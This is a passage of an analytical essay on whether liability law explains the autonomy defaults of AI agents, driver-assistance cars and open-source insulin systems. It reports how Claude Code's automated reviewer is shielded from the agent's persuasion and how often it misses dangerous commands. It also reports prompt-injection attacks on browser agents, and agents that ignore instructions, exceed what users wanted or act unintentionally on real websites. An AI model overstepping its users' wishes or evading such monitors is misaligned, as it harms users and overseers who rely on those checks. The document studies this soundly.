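More recent surveys suggest that any such fear has not stopped most large firms from adopting agents. Li cites a PwC survey of 308 senior American executives in which 79% said their companies were already adopting agents, and 66% reported measurable gains in productivity. Executives may exaggerate their companies' progress, and "adopting" could mean anything from a small trial to an agent that pays suppliers. The figures don't measure how many actions those agents take without approval.

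In May 2026 Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published more specific advice for deployers, *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw*, which draws on the experience of government agencies and companies including Grab, Microsoft and Tencent. It describes OpenClaw's settings as "permissive by default" and tells users to tighten them. It says people should approve financial transactions, deletions of critical data, code run in live systems and external messages sent on an organisation's behalf, but low-risk tasks can be fully automatic.

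IMDA recommends enforcing these approvals through the system's own controls where possible, because an agent may bypass or "forget" a written instruction, as Yue's did. It also recommends testing them, for example by asking OpenClaw to "clean up the folder" and checking that it shows a preview and waits for approval before deleting anything. Deployers should also move the agent's logs to permanent storage, because by default OpenClaw keeps them in a temporary folder that the computer clears whenever it restarts. This default helps explain why accidents are so hard to reconstruct, and changing it would help both insurers and claimants.

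IMDA's reasons mostly concern security and irreversible mistakes. By late April, a public database listed more than 400 vulnerabilities related to OpenClaw, including over 100 rated high in severity and over 10 rated critical. IMDA says people should be "meaningfully accountable" for agents, but its guidance doesn't discuss who would pay damages. The points at which it recommends approval are nearly the same as those in Google's Gemini Agent. A cautious company could therefore choose Google's default without considering lawsuits, which supports the security explanation.

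The guidance could still matter legally, because a court deciding whether a deployer had taken reasonable care might consider what public authorities recommended. A business that ignored the advice would then be easier to blame. If many businesses followed it for that reason, agent makers would see what looked like ordinary customer demand.

OpenClaw's default had not changed three months after the guidance appeared. IMDA advises organisations not to use the open-source version for critical work, and notes that more secure versions, such as Nvidia's NemoClaw, have emerged. Businesses that want a more restricted agent can buy or configure one, so OpenClaw can keep its permissive default for everyone else.

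## Commercial and open-source autonomy in cars and insulin pumps

Long before OpenClaw, companies and hobbyists were writing rival software to steer and brake cars and to decide how much insulin a pump delivers. Companies that sell these systems face product liability claims and safety regulators, while people who give code away mostly face neither. If liability determines autonomy, the free versions should do more without supervision than the commercial ones, or should have reached the same level of autonomy sooner.

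### Who has to watch the road

Engineers grade driving automation from 0 to 5 on a scale maintained by the standards body SAE International. The step from Level 2 to Level 3 matters most for liability. A Level 2 system can steer, accelerate and brake, but the driver must watch the road constantly and step in when the system makes a mistake. At Level 3 the car is in control, and drivers can legally text or watch a film (McDee, 2026), but they must take over when the car alerts them. A Level 4 car doesn't need a driver to take over, but it works only in certain places or conditions.

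On the scale for agents, a Level 3 driver resembles the approver, who can do something else until the agent asks for approval. A Level 2 driver has a harder job, because the car may head into danger without prompting the driver to take over. The level depends partly on what the maker tells drivers to do. A maker could sell much the same software at Level 2 with an instruction to watch the road, or at Level 3 without one, and that choice would largely determine who was at fault in a crash.

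### A letter to comma.ai

In 2016 George Hotz's start-up, comma.ai, was about to sell the comma one, a device that would make some ordinary cars steer and brake by themselves. On October 27 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) demanded information about the device in a letter to the company and warned that it could prohibit sales if it found a defect, Fortune (2016) reported. Hotz had until November 10 to answer fifteen questions or face a fine of $21,000 a day, according to The Truth About Cars' *Hotz Cancels Comma One Autonomous Driving Device After NHTSA Information Request* (2016).

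He cancelled the product the next day, writing on Twitter that he would much rather spend his life "building amazing tech than dealing with regulators and lawyers". About a month later comma.ai released its driving software as openpilot, under the same MIT licence that OpenClaw uses. The company has since sold devices on which drivers install openpilot themselves.

The company's willingness to give away software it would not sell supports the legal explanation less strongly than it first appears to, because the letter came from a safety regulator rather than a plaintiff, and nobody had yet bought the device or crashed with it. In the letter, quoted in The Truth About Cars' *These Are The 15 Questions That Caused George Hotz to Cancel* (2016), NHTSA wrote that it was concerned about the safety of "your customers and other road users" and urged Hotz to delay sales until he could ensure the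 device was safe, but it did not ask him to cancel.

Observers disagreed about how burdensome NHTSA's letter was. Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicle Company Shuts Down in Fear of Regulation* argues that NHTSA wanted only the safety evidence it expects from everyone in the industry, though having to answer under oath must have helped scare Hotz off. Robohub replied that the same questions are much harder for a tiny start-up to answer because it cannot do as much testing as a large carmaker. Sworn answers could also have become evidence in a later lawsuit, so liability may have made the letter more frightening.

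Releasing the code for free did not make the car more autonomous. Hotz had said that the comma one would not let drivers take naps, and openpilot is also a Level 2 system. The letter changed who installed the software and who vouched for it, but drivers still had to supervise it.

### Tesla, Mercedes and Waymo

The most autonomous cars on public roads belong to companies, including some that have accepted more responsibility than the law clearly required.

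| System | Level | Who must watch the road | Who answers for a crash, according to the maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| openpilot | 2 | The driver | The driver |
| Tesla Full Self-Driving (Supervised) | 2 | The driver | The driver |
| Mercedes Drive Pilot | 3 | Nobody, until the car asks | Mercedes, while the system is in control |
| Waymo | 4 | Nobody in the car | Waymo |

Tesla tells drivers that they are responsible for the car's speed and control whether its software is on or off (Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*). Its advertising gives a different impression. In July 2026, Tesla published *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Helps a Customer Maintain Independence*, about a 93-year-old woman who can now visit her son 400 miles away. In a footnote, Tesla adds that the driver must stay attentive and that the vehicle "is not autonomous".

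A commentator on TechYes guesses that Tesla's lawyers keep the system at Level 2 so that the driver stays responsible. If that is right, it is a clear case of liability limiting autonomy, but the reason may instead be that the software isn't good enough to drive without supervision. The two reasons are hard to separate, because a company with worse software would expect to lose more lawsuits at Level 3.

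Mercedes took the opposite approach with Drive Pilot, which in late 2023 became the first Level 3 system on sale in the United States. The company said it would accept responsibility for crashes the system caused while in control. A carmaker already has to pay when a defect in its car injures someone, so Mercedes mainly gave up the argument that the driver should have been watching.

Mercedes also limited Drive Pilot's speed, to 95 km/h (59 mph) in Germany and 60 km/h (37 mph) in the United States. The company told Carscoops that a higher US limit was "pending further regulatory approval". Mercedes therefore allowed the same system less autonomy in the United States and cited regulation as the reason.

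In January 2026 Mercedes dropped Drive Pilot from its new S-Class and replaced it with a Level 2 system. TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* attributes the decision to rising costs, limited usefulness and changes among suppliers. Those costs could include expected legal claims. But according to WardsAuto, Mercedes is still developing a Level 3 system for speeds of up to 81 mph and testing a driverless Level 4 taxi in Abu Dhabi. A company retreating from liability would be unlikely to choose those projects. Drivers may not have thought it worth paying for a feature that let them look away only in slow motorway traffic.

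Waymo accepts liability when its vehicle is responsible for a crash, because it owns both the technology and the fleet (TechYes). It therefore has the greatest legal exposure of the four, and it also gives its software the most autonomy. This is less surprising if liability works as in the worked example, where a maker that pays for all the harm buys the safeguard and still lets most actions proceed without approval. Waymo confines its cars to mapped areas and uses more sensors than Tesla (TechSpot). It also collects the fares, so it earns much of the value that the extra autonomy creates.

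### Benavides v. Tesla

On April 25, 2019, Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside a parked SUV near Key Largo, Florida. George McGee was driving towards them in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, a Level 2 system, switched on. He had pressed the accelerator to go 62 mph, above Autopilot's limit of 45 mph on that road. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it, and the car ran a stop sign and hit the SUV. The crash killed Benavides Leon and severely injured Angulo.

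McGee's car detected the stop sign, the SUV and a pedestrian but did not brake or sound a warning, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). In the three months he had owned the car, Autopilot had locked him out 23 times for not paying attention. He would often pull over, shift into park and back into drive, and resume using Autopilot. Approval prompts for AI agents offer about as little protection as these lockouts if users just click through them.

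In June 2025 the court let a jury decide whether Autopilot was defective. Tesla stated in the owner's manual that Autopilot's steering feature was only for highways and fully attentive drivers, but it let drivers use the feature on a two-lane country road. The claimants argued that Tesla should have blocked this and monitored drivers better. Tesla replied that at Level 2 the driver decides when to use the system, and that a manufacturer is not required to prevent irresponsible driving.

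The claimants also cited General Motors' Super Cruise, which already worked only on the roads it was designed for, as evidence that a safer design was feasible. The comparison is also some evidence against the legal explanation, because two wealthy American carmakers facing the same product liability law chose very different limits for similar systems.

In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Tesla's share of the compensation was $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages (Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026)). McGee had already settled with the victims.

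These figures suggest roughly how much compensation a Level 2 label can save a maker. If $42.6 million was 33% of the loss, the jurors valued the whole loss at about $129 million. If Tesla had sold the car as Level 3 and told McGee he could look away, the jurors would have had little reason to assign him two-thirds of the blame, and Tesla might have owed all $129 million. To pay no more compensation at Level 3 than at Level 2, Tesla would have to make such crashes a third as common.

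The label protects a maker even better against claims from its own customers. In most states, a driver who was 67% at fault would have recovered nothing, as Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* explains. Most people who had died in earlier Autopilot crashes were the drivers. McGee took most of the blame, like the operator in a moral crumple zone, but Tesla was still liable to a bystander and for punitive damages, which made up more than four-fifths of the award.

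Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. In July the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) and other business groups urged the appeals court to throw out the verdict, arguing that it would create a duty to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to reverse the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The cut would leave Tesla owing about $170 million. The appeal was still pending after those filings.

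Regulators influenced Autopilot before the jury did. In December 2023, about 20 months before the verdict, Tesla recalled its cars to strengthen Autopilot's warnings after NHTSA concluded that the system did too little to keep drivers attentive. But the recall did not restrict Autopilot to the roads it was designed for, and NHTSA later counted 20 crashes in recalled cars. Even this modest change required pressure from the regulator, though the many pending lawsuits may have made Tesla more willing to agree to it.

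### How a closed loop doses insulin

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lets the body use sugar from the blood. Too little insulin can cause ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid, while too much causes hypoglycaemia, or low blood sugar, which can lead to seizures and death. Unless a device does it for them, patients have to work out their doses themselves several times a day.

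A closed-loop system automates much of this. A sensor under the skin measures glucose, typically every five minutes. An algorithm on a phone or small computer predicts where the level is heading, and a pump raises or lowers the insulin. The system can make up to 288 adjustments a day, many while the patient is asleep, so asking for approval each time would defeat the purpose of automating them.

*A European regulatory pathway for Tidepool loop* (Downey, O’Donnell and colleagues, 2023) describes how Loop, one of the open-source systems, predicts glucose by adding four effects to the current reading. Suppose glucose is 160 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). The rest of a meal should add 50, insulin already in the body should subtract 70, the recent upward trend adds 15, and a correction for errors in earlier predictions subtracts 5. The forecast is then 160 + 50 − 70 + 15 − 5 = 150. If the target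 is 110 and one unit of insulin lowers glucose by 50, the patient needs about 0.8 of a unit more.

Most automated insulin systems are hybrids, meaning that users still tell them about meals. Some software built by volunteers can work without this. *Full closed loop open‐source algorithm performance comparison in pigs with diabetes* tested two open-source systems without announcing meals. AndroidAPS kept glucose in the target range 58% of the time and Loop 35%. Volunteers built both systems, so differences in their makers' liability probably don't explain the gap.

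### Patients who built their own

Dana Lewis, who has type 1 diabetes, and her partner wrote an algorithm that connected an older insulin pump to a glucose sensor before any company sold an automated system. In 2015 they published the code and instructions, according to MDedge's *‘DIY’ artificial pancreas systems found to be safe, effective* (2022). Their project, OpenAPS, belonged to a movement of patients and parents whose slogan was "We are not waiting". Loop brought the idea to iPhones, and AndroidAPS to Android phones. The first commercial hybrid system, Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, won FDA approval in September 2016.

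About 1,500 people used the three open-source systems in 2019 (*The changing landscape of automated insulin delivery*). That year the FDA warned patients against unapproved devices and algorithms, after a report that one such combination had led to an insulin overdose. Even after companies began selling closed-loop systems, many users stayed with the open-source ones because they were cheaper and easier to customise.

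It is unclear whether the developers would be liable under British law if one of these systems harmed its user, according to *#WeAreNotWaiting DIY artificial pancreas systems and challenges for the law* (Dickson, Bell and colleagues, 2021). A court would have to decide whether people who upload code are producers, and which of the many contributors made the final product. Users might also have accepted the risk by putting so much effort into building the system. An OpenClaw user who set it up by pasting a single command has done far less to show that they understood the danger.

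A claimant might turn to the pump's manufacturer instead, as patients with broken jaw implants turned to DuPont. Some manufacturers knowingly left their pumps open to outside software, and Dickson and colleagues think this could count as a defect, although the manufacturers' warnings might protect them. A doctor who gave wrong technical advice could also be negligent. But liability can sometimes penalise people for allowing too little autonomy, since a doctor who withheld supplies to stop a patient from using a closed loop could be negligent if the patient then came to harm.

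### The CREATE trial

The best evidence on the safety of the volunteers' systems is CREATE, a randomised trial in New Zealand reported in *Open-Source Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 1 Diabetes* (Burnside, Lewis and colleagues, 2022). In the trial, 44 patients used a modified version of AndroidAPS running the OpenAPS algorithm, and 53 used a pump and a sensor with no algorithm connecting them. Of the 97 patients, 48 were children aged 7 to 15. The trial lasted 24 weeks, and the researchers compared the share of the final two weeks that each group spent with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL.

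| | At the start | At 24 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source closed loop | 61.2% of the time in range | 71.2% |
| Pump and sensor only | 57.7% | 54.5% |

After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 9.2 to 18.8), or an extra 3 hours and 21 minutes a day in the target range for patients using the closed loop. The system worked about equally well for children and adults. Nobody in either group had severe hypoglycaemia or ketoacidosis. Two people left the open-source group because of connection problems.

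The trial is strong evidence that the algorithm controls glucose better than patients do without one, but much weaker evidence about rare serious events, because the open-source group amounted to only about 20 years of use (44 people for 24 weeks each). Even if no serious events occurred in that time, the true rate could still be as high as 15 per 100 users a year, by the standard rule of thumb of dividing 3 by the years of use. Patients in the trial also used equipment that the researchers had chosen, whereas people at home put together their own.

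CREATE did not compare open-source systems with commercial ones either, because no one in the control group had a commercial closed loop. In a small British study, 30 people with home-built systems spent 78.5% of their time in range over six months, against 68.2% for 38 people with Medtronic's 670G, according to *A scoping review of Do-It-Yourself Automated Insulin Delivery system (DIY AID) use*. Severe hypoglycaemia was not significantly more common in either group. But patients chose their own systems, and people who can build a medical device from online instructions probably manage their diabetes unusually well. A 20-person randomised trial of AndroidAPS had similar results to commercial systems (Wilkinson and de Bock, 2023, *Analysis of “Hybrid Closed Loop Using a Do-It-Yourself Artificial Pancreas System”*).

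### The route to an approved version of Loop

Tidepool, a non-profit founded in 2013 by Howard Look, the parent of a child with diabetes, decided to turn Loop into an app that people could download without building it themselves. Look told T1D Exchange that in 2018 Tidepool brought the volunteers' source code into its own quality management system for regulated products. The FDA cleared Tidepool Loop in January 2023, the first time a regulator had accepted an automated insulin app based on an algorithm designed by patients.

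Tidepool had to show that its app was substantially equivalent to one already on the market and submit a study of its safety and performance. The app still could not launch, because it needed a pump that the FDA had cleared to work with outside controllers, and in November 2023 no manufacturer had yet provided one. Americans could not buy a pump that used Tidepool's algorithm until 2025, ten years after Lewis and her partner published theirs. Any change to the algorithm that could affect safety needs a new FDA submission, while users of the original Loop can install a change as soon as somebody writes it.

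### Approval, lawsuits and other people's risk

Volunteers gave patients an automated insulin system before companies did, but Tesla was selling Autopilot a year before openpilot appeared, and nobody has built a free equivalent of Waymo. Cost is part of the reason. Lewis could connect a pump and a sensor she already had, whereas a driverless taxi service needs a fleet of cars, expensive sensors and detailed maps. OpenClaw is more like the insulin systems, since it connects existing AI models to accounts and computers people already use.

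The insulin studies found no sign that the greater autonomy of the volunteers' systems caused more harm than commercial systems did, though they could have missed a modest increase in rare accidents. For cars, a fair comparison would need crash rates for openpilot and commercial systems on similar roads with similar drivers. Benavides Leon's death shows only that a wealthy company's product can kill a bystander even when lawsuits are a real threat.

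Safety regulation explains the delay in insulin pumps better than liability does. Tidepool worked from the volunteers' code, and most of its delay came from getting clearance and finding a pump. Fear of lawsuits may have made pump manufacturers reluctant to take part, but they also had to get their pumps cleared. Medtronic had less to fear from lawsuits than most companies, because its 670G had the kind of approval that *Riegel v. Medtronic* protects. The 670G still reached patients later than the volunteers' systems did. In cars, too, a regulator's letter ended the comma one, and regulatory approval set Drive Pilot's speed limit.

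Companies can release an ordinary inbox agent without a regulator's approval, so this explanation does not apply to the autonomy gap. Liability could have more influence where regulators have less, but the evidence from cars and insulin pumps cannot establish whether it does.

The two technologies also differ in who can get hurt. Someone who installs a home-built insulin system bears most of the risk, and many of the developers use the software themselves, so they have a strong reason to be careful even if nobody can sue them. The main exception is a child whose parents build the system, because the child bears a risk the parents chose. A driver who relies on Autopilot or openpilot also endangers pedestrians and other motorists, who never agreed to the risk.

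An AI agent can harm its owner or other people. Summer Yue lost her own email, while a stranger allegedly lost a place in the fitness class. The insulin systems' good safety record therefore offers some reassurance about agents that can damage only their owners' files, but very little about agents that can act on other people's accounts.

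## Testing the claim on agents: permissions compared across makers and over time

AI agents offer a more direct test than cars or insulin pumps. Several makers publish their agents' default settings, and in 2026 Anthropic reversed the default of a widely used agent without a matching change in American liability law. If liability rules determine autonomy, companies under the same law should ship similar defaults, and a company should loosen its defaults only when it expects to pay less in damages per action.

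### Comet and ChatGPT Agent

In their index of 30 agents, Staufer and colleagues placed Perplexity's Comet at levels 4 to 5 on the five-level autonomy scale, the highest range in the index, and OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent at levels 2 to 4. ChatGPT Agent asks the user to approve sensitive steps such as checkout. Comet works alone once the user has sent a request, and the user cannot easily steer it until it has finished.

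Perplexity and OpenAI are both American companies with consumer products, so they face broadly the same liability law. If liability rules determined how much autonomy agents are given, we would expect the two companies' agents to be more alike.

Security doesn't explain them either. Comet reads pages from all over the web, and in 2025 security researchers found several ways to give it commands through hostile text. Staufer and colleagues found no published safety evaluation of Comet and no outside testing. A maker that set autonomy by what was safe would probably have added more checks. Demand is a better explanation, because people who install an AI browser want it to finish errands for them. Other browser agents also tend to be at levels 4 to 5, while ordinary chat assistants are at levels 1 to 3.

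A defender of the legal explanation could reply that Perplexity is a start-up with less to lose than OpenAI, and that the explanation predicts similar defaults only if both companies can pay damages. Perplexity's dispute with Amazon also suggests that its managers are unusually willing to take legal risks. Both replies are plausible, but they make the explanation harder to test, because almost any difference between two companies could come from their wealth or their willingness to take such risks.

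The scores are rough because Staufer and colleagues worked from public documents and did not test how the agents behaved. The two ranges overlap at level 4 and describe the agents as of December 31, 2025.

### Open code with a company behind it

Of the 30 agents, 23 are fully closed. Companies have published the code of the agent software behind the other seven: Alibaba's MobileAgent, Browser Use, ByteDance's Agent TARS, Google's Gemini CLI, n8n, OpenAI's Codex and WRITER. None of them is a volunteer project like the early OpenClaw, so the index cannot show how volunteers and companies differ. Comparing these seven with the closed agents could still show whether agents with open code tend to be more autonomous, but seven is a very small sample.

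The type of agent seems to matter more than whether its code is open. Browser Use is open and Comet is closed, yet neither lets the user step in during a task. Businesses can run automations at levels 3 to 5 whether they build them with n8n or with closed products from IBM and Microsoft.

Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to stop two of the seven open agents (MobileAgent and n8n) and two of the 23 closed ones. Open agents therefore look slightly worse on emergency stops, but the difference may be due to chance. If openness made no difference, at least two of the four agents would still be open about 22% of the time.

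Codex and Gemini CLI are the most informative of the seven, because their owners, OpenAI and Google, also sell closed agents. Programmers run both from the command line on their own computers, much as people run OpenClaw. OpenAI ships Codex with network access off and uses the operating system to confine it, typically to the folder the user is working in. Codex works freely inside that boundary and asks before crossing it. OpenAI says the user answers these requests by default, though its *Auto-review* describes an option that sends them to a second AI model instead.

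Gemini CLI probably asks for confirmation more often. Staufer and colleagues report that three command-line agents require confirmation before they edit files or run commands. They don't name the three, but only four agents in the index work mainly through files and terminal commands, so Gemini CLI is very likely one of the three. Docker, which makes tools for programmers, set a similar default for its own agent, which uses read-only tools freely and asks before doing anything else.

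OpenAI and Google therefore kept their checks when they made their code open source. The legal explanation predicts this, because a company that publishes its code is still easy to find and has assets to lose in a lawsuit. Their caution counts against the idea that open-source software is permissive by nature. But both companies also sell to businesses and have reputations to protect, so the other explanations fit too.

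Codex also shows why counting permission prompts is a poor way to measure autonomy. An agent confined to one folder can do a lot there without asking, and the confinement limits the damage it can do. By default, OpenClaw runs without permission prompts, and it is confined only if the user sets that up.

### How Claude Code stopped asking

Claude Code is Anthropic's agent, mainly for programmers. It used to need the user's approval before it changed a file or ran a command. On March 24, 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced an alternative that customers on the Team plan could switch on. Anthropic made it available to everyone on July 10. On August 14 it became the default for new sessions on individual and Team plans, a change Anthropic had announced a week earlier in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

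In auto mode, a second AI model reviews risky actions in place of the user. It blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's systems, and Claude Code then looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the reviewing model sees the user's messages and the proposed actions but not the agent's commentary, so that the agent cannot persuade it to make a bad decision.

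The user was an approver and is now closer to an observer. By the five levels' definition of autonomy, Claude Code became more autonomous, even if the new check makes it safer.

Anthropic's main argument was that approval prompts had stopped working. Users approved 97% of them. To see whether people would notice a dangerous request, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research firm and gave them coding work. Partway through, it changed the text of one approval prompt to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run.

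| | Dangerous commands stopped | Share of 1,053 |
|---|---|---|
| Testers | 143 | 13.6% |
| Automated check | 937 | 89.0% |
| Either of them | 943 | 89.6% |

The check blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers blocked only six that the check would have allowed. Keeping the prompts alongside the check would therefore have blocked very few more commands. Testers also became less likely to stop dangerous commands during a session, blocking about 17% of them early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

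The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for, and they worked in a test environment where they had nothing of their own to lose. A programmer who approves commands on an employer's live database may review them more carefully. Anthropic, which sells the product, also designed the study. Still, the difference is so large that real users would have to be several times more careful than the testers to match the check.

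Data from real use point the same way. Anthropic looked at sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, an AI model graded the sessions, and the two groups may have differed in other ways because users chose their own mode.

The check is weaker on realistic mistakes than the headline figure suggests. Anthropic's earlier engineering account reports that it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted. In most of those misses, the check identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. Anthropic wrote that for someone who reviews every action carefully, switching to the check was "arguably a regression".

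### Negligence, blame and better defences

The tester study changes the result of the earlier Hand formula example, in which a one-dollar prompt saved $5 in expected harm. If users catch only 13.6% of dangerous commands, the prompt saves 68 cents, which is less than it costs, so leaving it out is no longer negligent. An automated check that catches 89% saves $4.45. A company worried about negligence claims could therefore have made the same switch as Anthropic. Now that Anthropic has published these figures, it would also struggle to persuade a court that prompts alone were reasonable care.

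Blame-placing explains the change less well. If a command deletes the wrong files in auto mode, the company can't cite the user's approval, because its own model allowed the command and the user may never have seen it. A company that valued prompts mainly as evidence of consent would have kept them, even if they prevented few accidents. It might have offered auto mode only to people who deliberately chose it, as Anthropic did until August. But Anthropic's consumer terms still make users responsible for what the agent does, so the company may have decided it didn't also need the prompts.

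If the security explanation is right, autonomy should rise as defences improve, and the timing fits. Anthropic commissioned the testing firm Trajectory Labs to attack agents with instructions hidden in the material they read. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. Even without auto mode's check, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was 0.09%, so most of the protection comes from the models themselves.

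In the same tests, 5.83% of attacks succeeded against an OpenAI model in Codex with automated review switched on. If OpenAI's own results were similar, they would be a good reason to keep the user as the default reviewer. But Trajectory Labs tested both agents through its own browser tools rather than the companies' protected ones, and OpenAI updated its reviewer soon afterwards.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) agrees that constant approval requests don't keep people safe. He is less sure about auto mode, because it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the tester study. He worries most about prompt injection and doubts that any automated check could catch a malicious software package whose installation looks routine. He wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results and prefers to run agents where they cannot reach anything that would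 cause harm.

If Willison is right, a rare attack could still hurt many users at once. Ordinary accidents would become less common, but the largest possible claim against Anthropic would stay the same. A company that mainly feared a ruinous lawsuit would have been slower to make the change.

### The permissions users had already granted

Many users had removed the prompts before Anthropic did. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reported that new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users who had completed 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. They seem to have moved from approving actions in advance to watching the agent and stepping in.

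By the summer, a quarter of sessions started with the prompts off. According to Anthropic, nearly half of those who used Claude Code from the command line had written a standing rule that let it run almost any command. The cautious default had already stopped restricting these people much, and auto mode gave them more protection than they had before.

This is good evidence for the demand explanation, which predicts that prompts disappear as customers tire of them. It also shows that a liability rule aimed at the default might achieve little, because many users would have gone on switching the prompts off even if a court had required Anthropic to keep them.

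People did pay attention to some requests. Users rejected 39% of the whole plans that Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of single permission requests. A plan shows what the agent is trying to do, while a single command may mean little to the person approving it. A maker that wanted human review to prevent harm could therefore ask for approval less often, but on larger decisions.

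### Business customers and a wider public

Anthropic moved more slowly with large customers. In August, it kept auto mode optional on its Enterprise plan and for companies that reach Claude through its programming interface or a cloud provider, saying it wanted to give administrators time to review the change. The payroll company Gusto had already adopted auto mode because its engineers were tired of prompts and were bypassing all the checks. The self-driving company Nuro was already using it to run research agents overnight.

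By late November Anthropic had made auto mode the default for interactive sessions on every plan and provider, though administrators can turn it off across their organisation. The delay fits the view that liability works through deployers, since a business that is liable for its agents' mistakes has reason to examine a looser default first. But careful businesses would want time to test a new security system even if nobody could sue them, and the delay lasted only a few months.

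Organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American law that protects medical records, are an exception and still start with manual approval. This is the clearest case in which an agent's default depends on a customer's legal position. But regulators enforce HIPAA, so the exception resembles the speed limit on Mercedes's Drive Pilot more than a response to lawsuits. These organisations can switch auto mode on. Garner Health, which has 550 employees, made auto mode the default for all of them, though Anthropic does not say whether Garner uses the HIPAA configuration.

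On October 22, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week in most of its other Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. The demand explanation does not obviously predict this. Steinberger had expected a less technical audience to need more caution, yet Anthropic gave its wider audience the default it had first given programmers. It may have thought less technical users were even less able to judge a permission prompt. But the evidence it published was specifically about Claude Code, and a reviewer that works well on programming commands may be worse at judging an email or a purchase.

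Businesses that build their own agents on Claude seem to keep people more involved. In a sample of nearly a million actions through its programming interface, Anthropic estimated that 73% had a person in the loop in some way and 0.8% were irreversible. These estimates are approximate because Claude made them by looking at one action at a time. Almost half of the actions were software engineering, where people can undo most mistakes. The low share of irreversible actions may help explain why Anthropic thought it could remove prompts without causing many serious losses.

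### OpenClaw's default since May

OpenClaw still runs commands on its user's machine without asking, as its security documentation stated in May 2026. Around the same time, it added its own automated reviewer, described in *Safer Than YOLO*. The reviewer can allow a single low-risk command and refers anything doubtful to a person. OpenClaw left it off by default, writing, "We are not changing the default today." It recommended the reviewer for large businesses and said it might later make it the default for more users.

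Some later documentation is less clear. In July, OpenClaw explained how to turn approvals off without mentioning that they were already off, and included a sample configuration that blocks commands. A reader could easily have concluded that the agent asked for approval by default. OpenClaw's *Security* claims "conservative defaults", but this refers mainly to who can contact the agent, not what it may do.

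In September, OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions* still described running without approval as the default for a trusted operator. In late November, OpenClaw listed full access with no prompts as the default for commands that run directly on the user's machine. If the user has set up an isolated environment, OpenClaw blocks commands there by default until the user allows them.

OpenClaw did tighten some settings for people who use approvals. Since August, "always allow" has covered a command only in the folder where the user approved it, and older saved "always allow" approvals no longer work. The project did this although its legal position had hardly changed, so it evidently cares about some risks for reasons other than lawsuits.

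By November, neither Claude Code nor OpenClaw routinely asked a person before running a command. The autonomy gap had narrowed a great deal because the company had moved towards the open-source project's approach. The main remaining difference was Claude Code's automated check, which OpenClaw lacked by default.

### The changes beside the law

Companies have also withdrawn autonomy. On October 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, and it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. No court had ordered the suspension. Liability is supposed to make companies care about strangers, such as the owners of those websites, but Anthropic also had to consider regulators and its reputation. Less than two weeks later, it announced wider use of auto mode, so it loosened the defaults of its products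 while restricting its own tests.

| 2026 | Changes to agents | Events in law |
|---|---|---|
| March | Anthropic offers auto mode as an option | A judge orders Perplexity's assistant to stop using Amazon, but an appeals court suspends the order |
| May to June | OpenClaw adds an automated reviewer but leaves it off | A court lets most claims against Workday proceed |
| August | Anthropic makes auto mode the default on most Claude Code plans | The appeals court sides with Perplexity |
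| October | Anthropic suspends internet access in evaluations, then extends auto mode to other apps | Eight states sue OpenAI, and Germany adopts the new EU liability rules |

None of these legal events gave AI companies the protection that volunteers have. The ruling for Perplexity came closest, but it concerned access to a website and left liability for harm undecided. Anthropic had also begun testing auto mode with customers months earlier. If fear of lawsuits had been the main reason for keeping the prompts, they should have stayed until the law changed or the expected harm fell.

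The timing fits the legal explanation less well in Europe, where strict liability for software was due to begin about six weeks after Anthropic extended auto mode to its other apps. A defender could answer that Claude Code mostly handles work data, which the new rules don't cover, but that answer is weaker for apps that people also use privately. Alternatively, Anthropic may have wanted to loosen its defaults before the deadline because a large enough change afterwards could bring an existing product under the new law, though there is no evidence that it reasoned this way.

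The better defence is that expected harm fell. On Anthropic's figures, an action in auto mode is less likely to cause damage than one a tired user approved, so a company that paid for every accident would also have switched to auto mode. In the worked example, the maker under strict liability raised the share of actions it allowed without approval from 56% to 71% once it had a good safeguard. Approval prompts may have been the best safeguard a company could offer until a reliable automated check existed.

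A negligence rule fits the outcome even more closely. In the worked example, neither the maker under a negligence rule nor the one with a complete disclaimer asked for approval, but only the first bought the safeguard. Claude Code and OpenClaw now differ in much the same way. If liability explains this difference, it affects whether an agent's actions are checked at all more than how often a person has to approve them.

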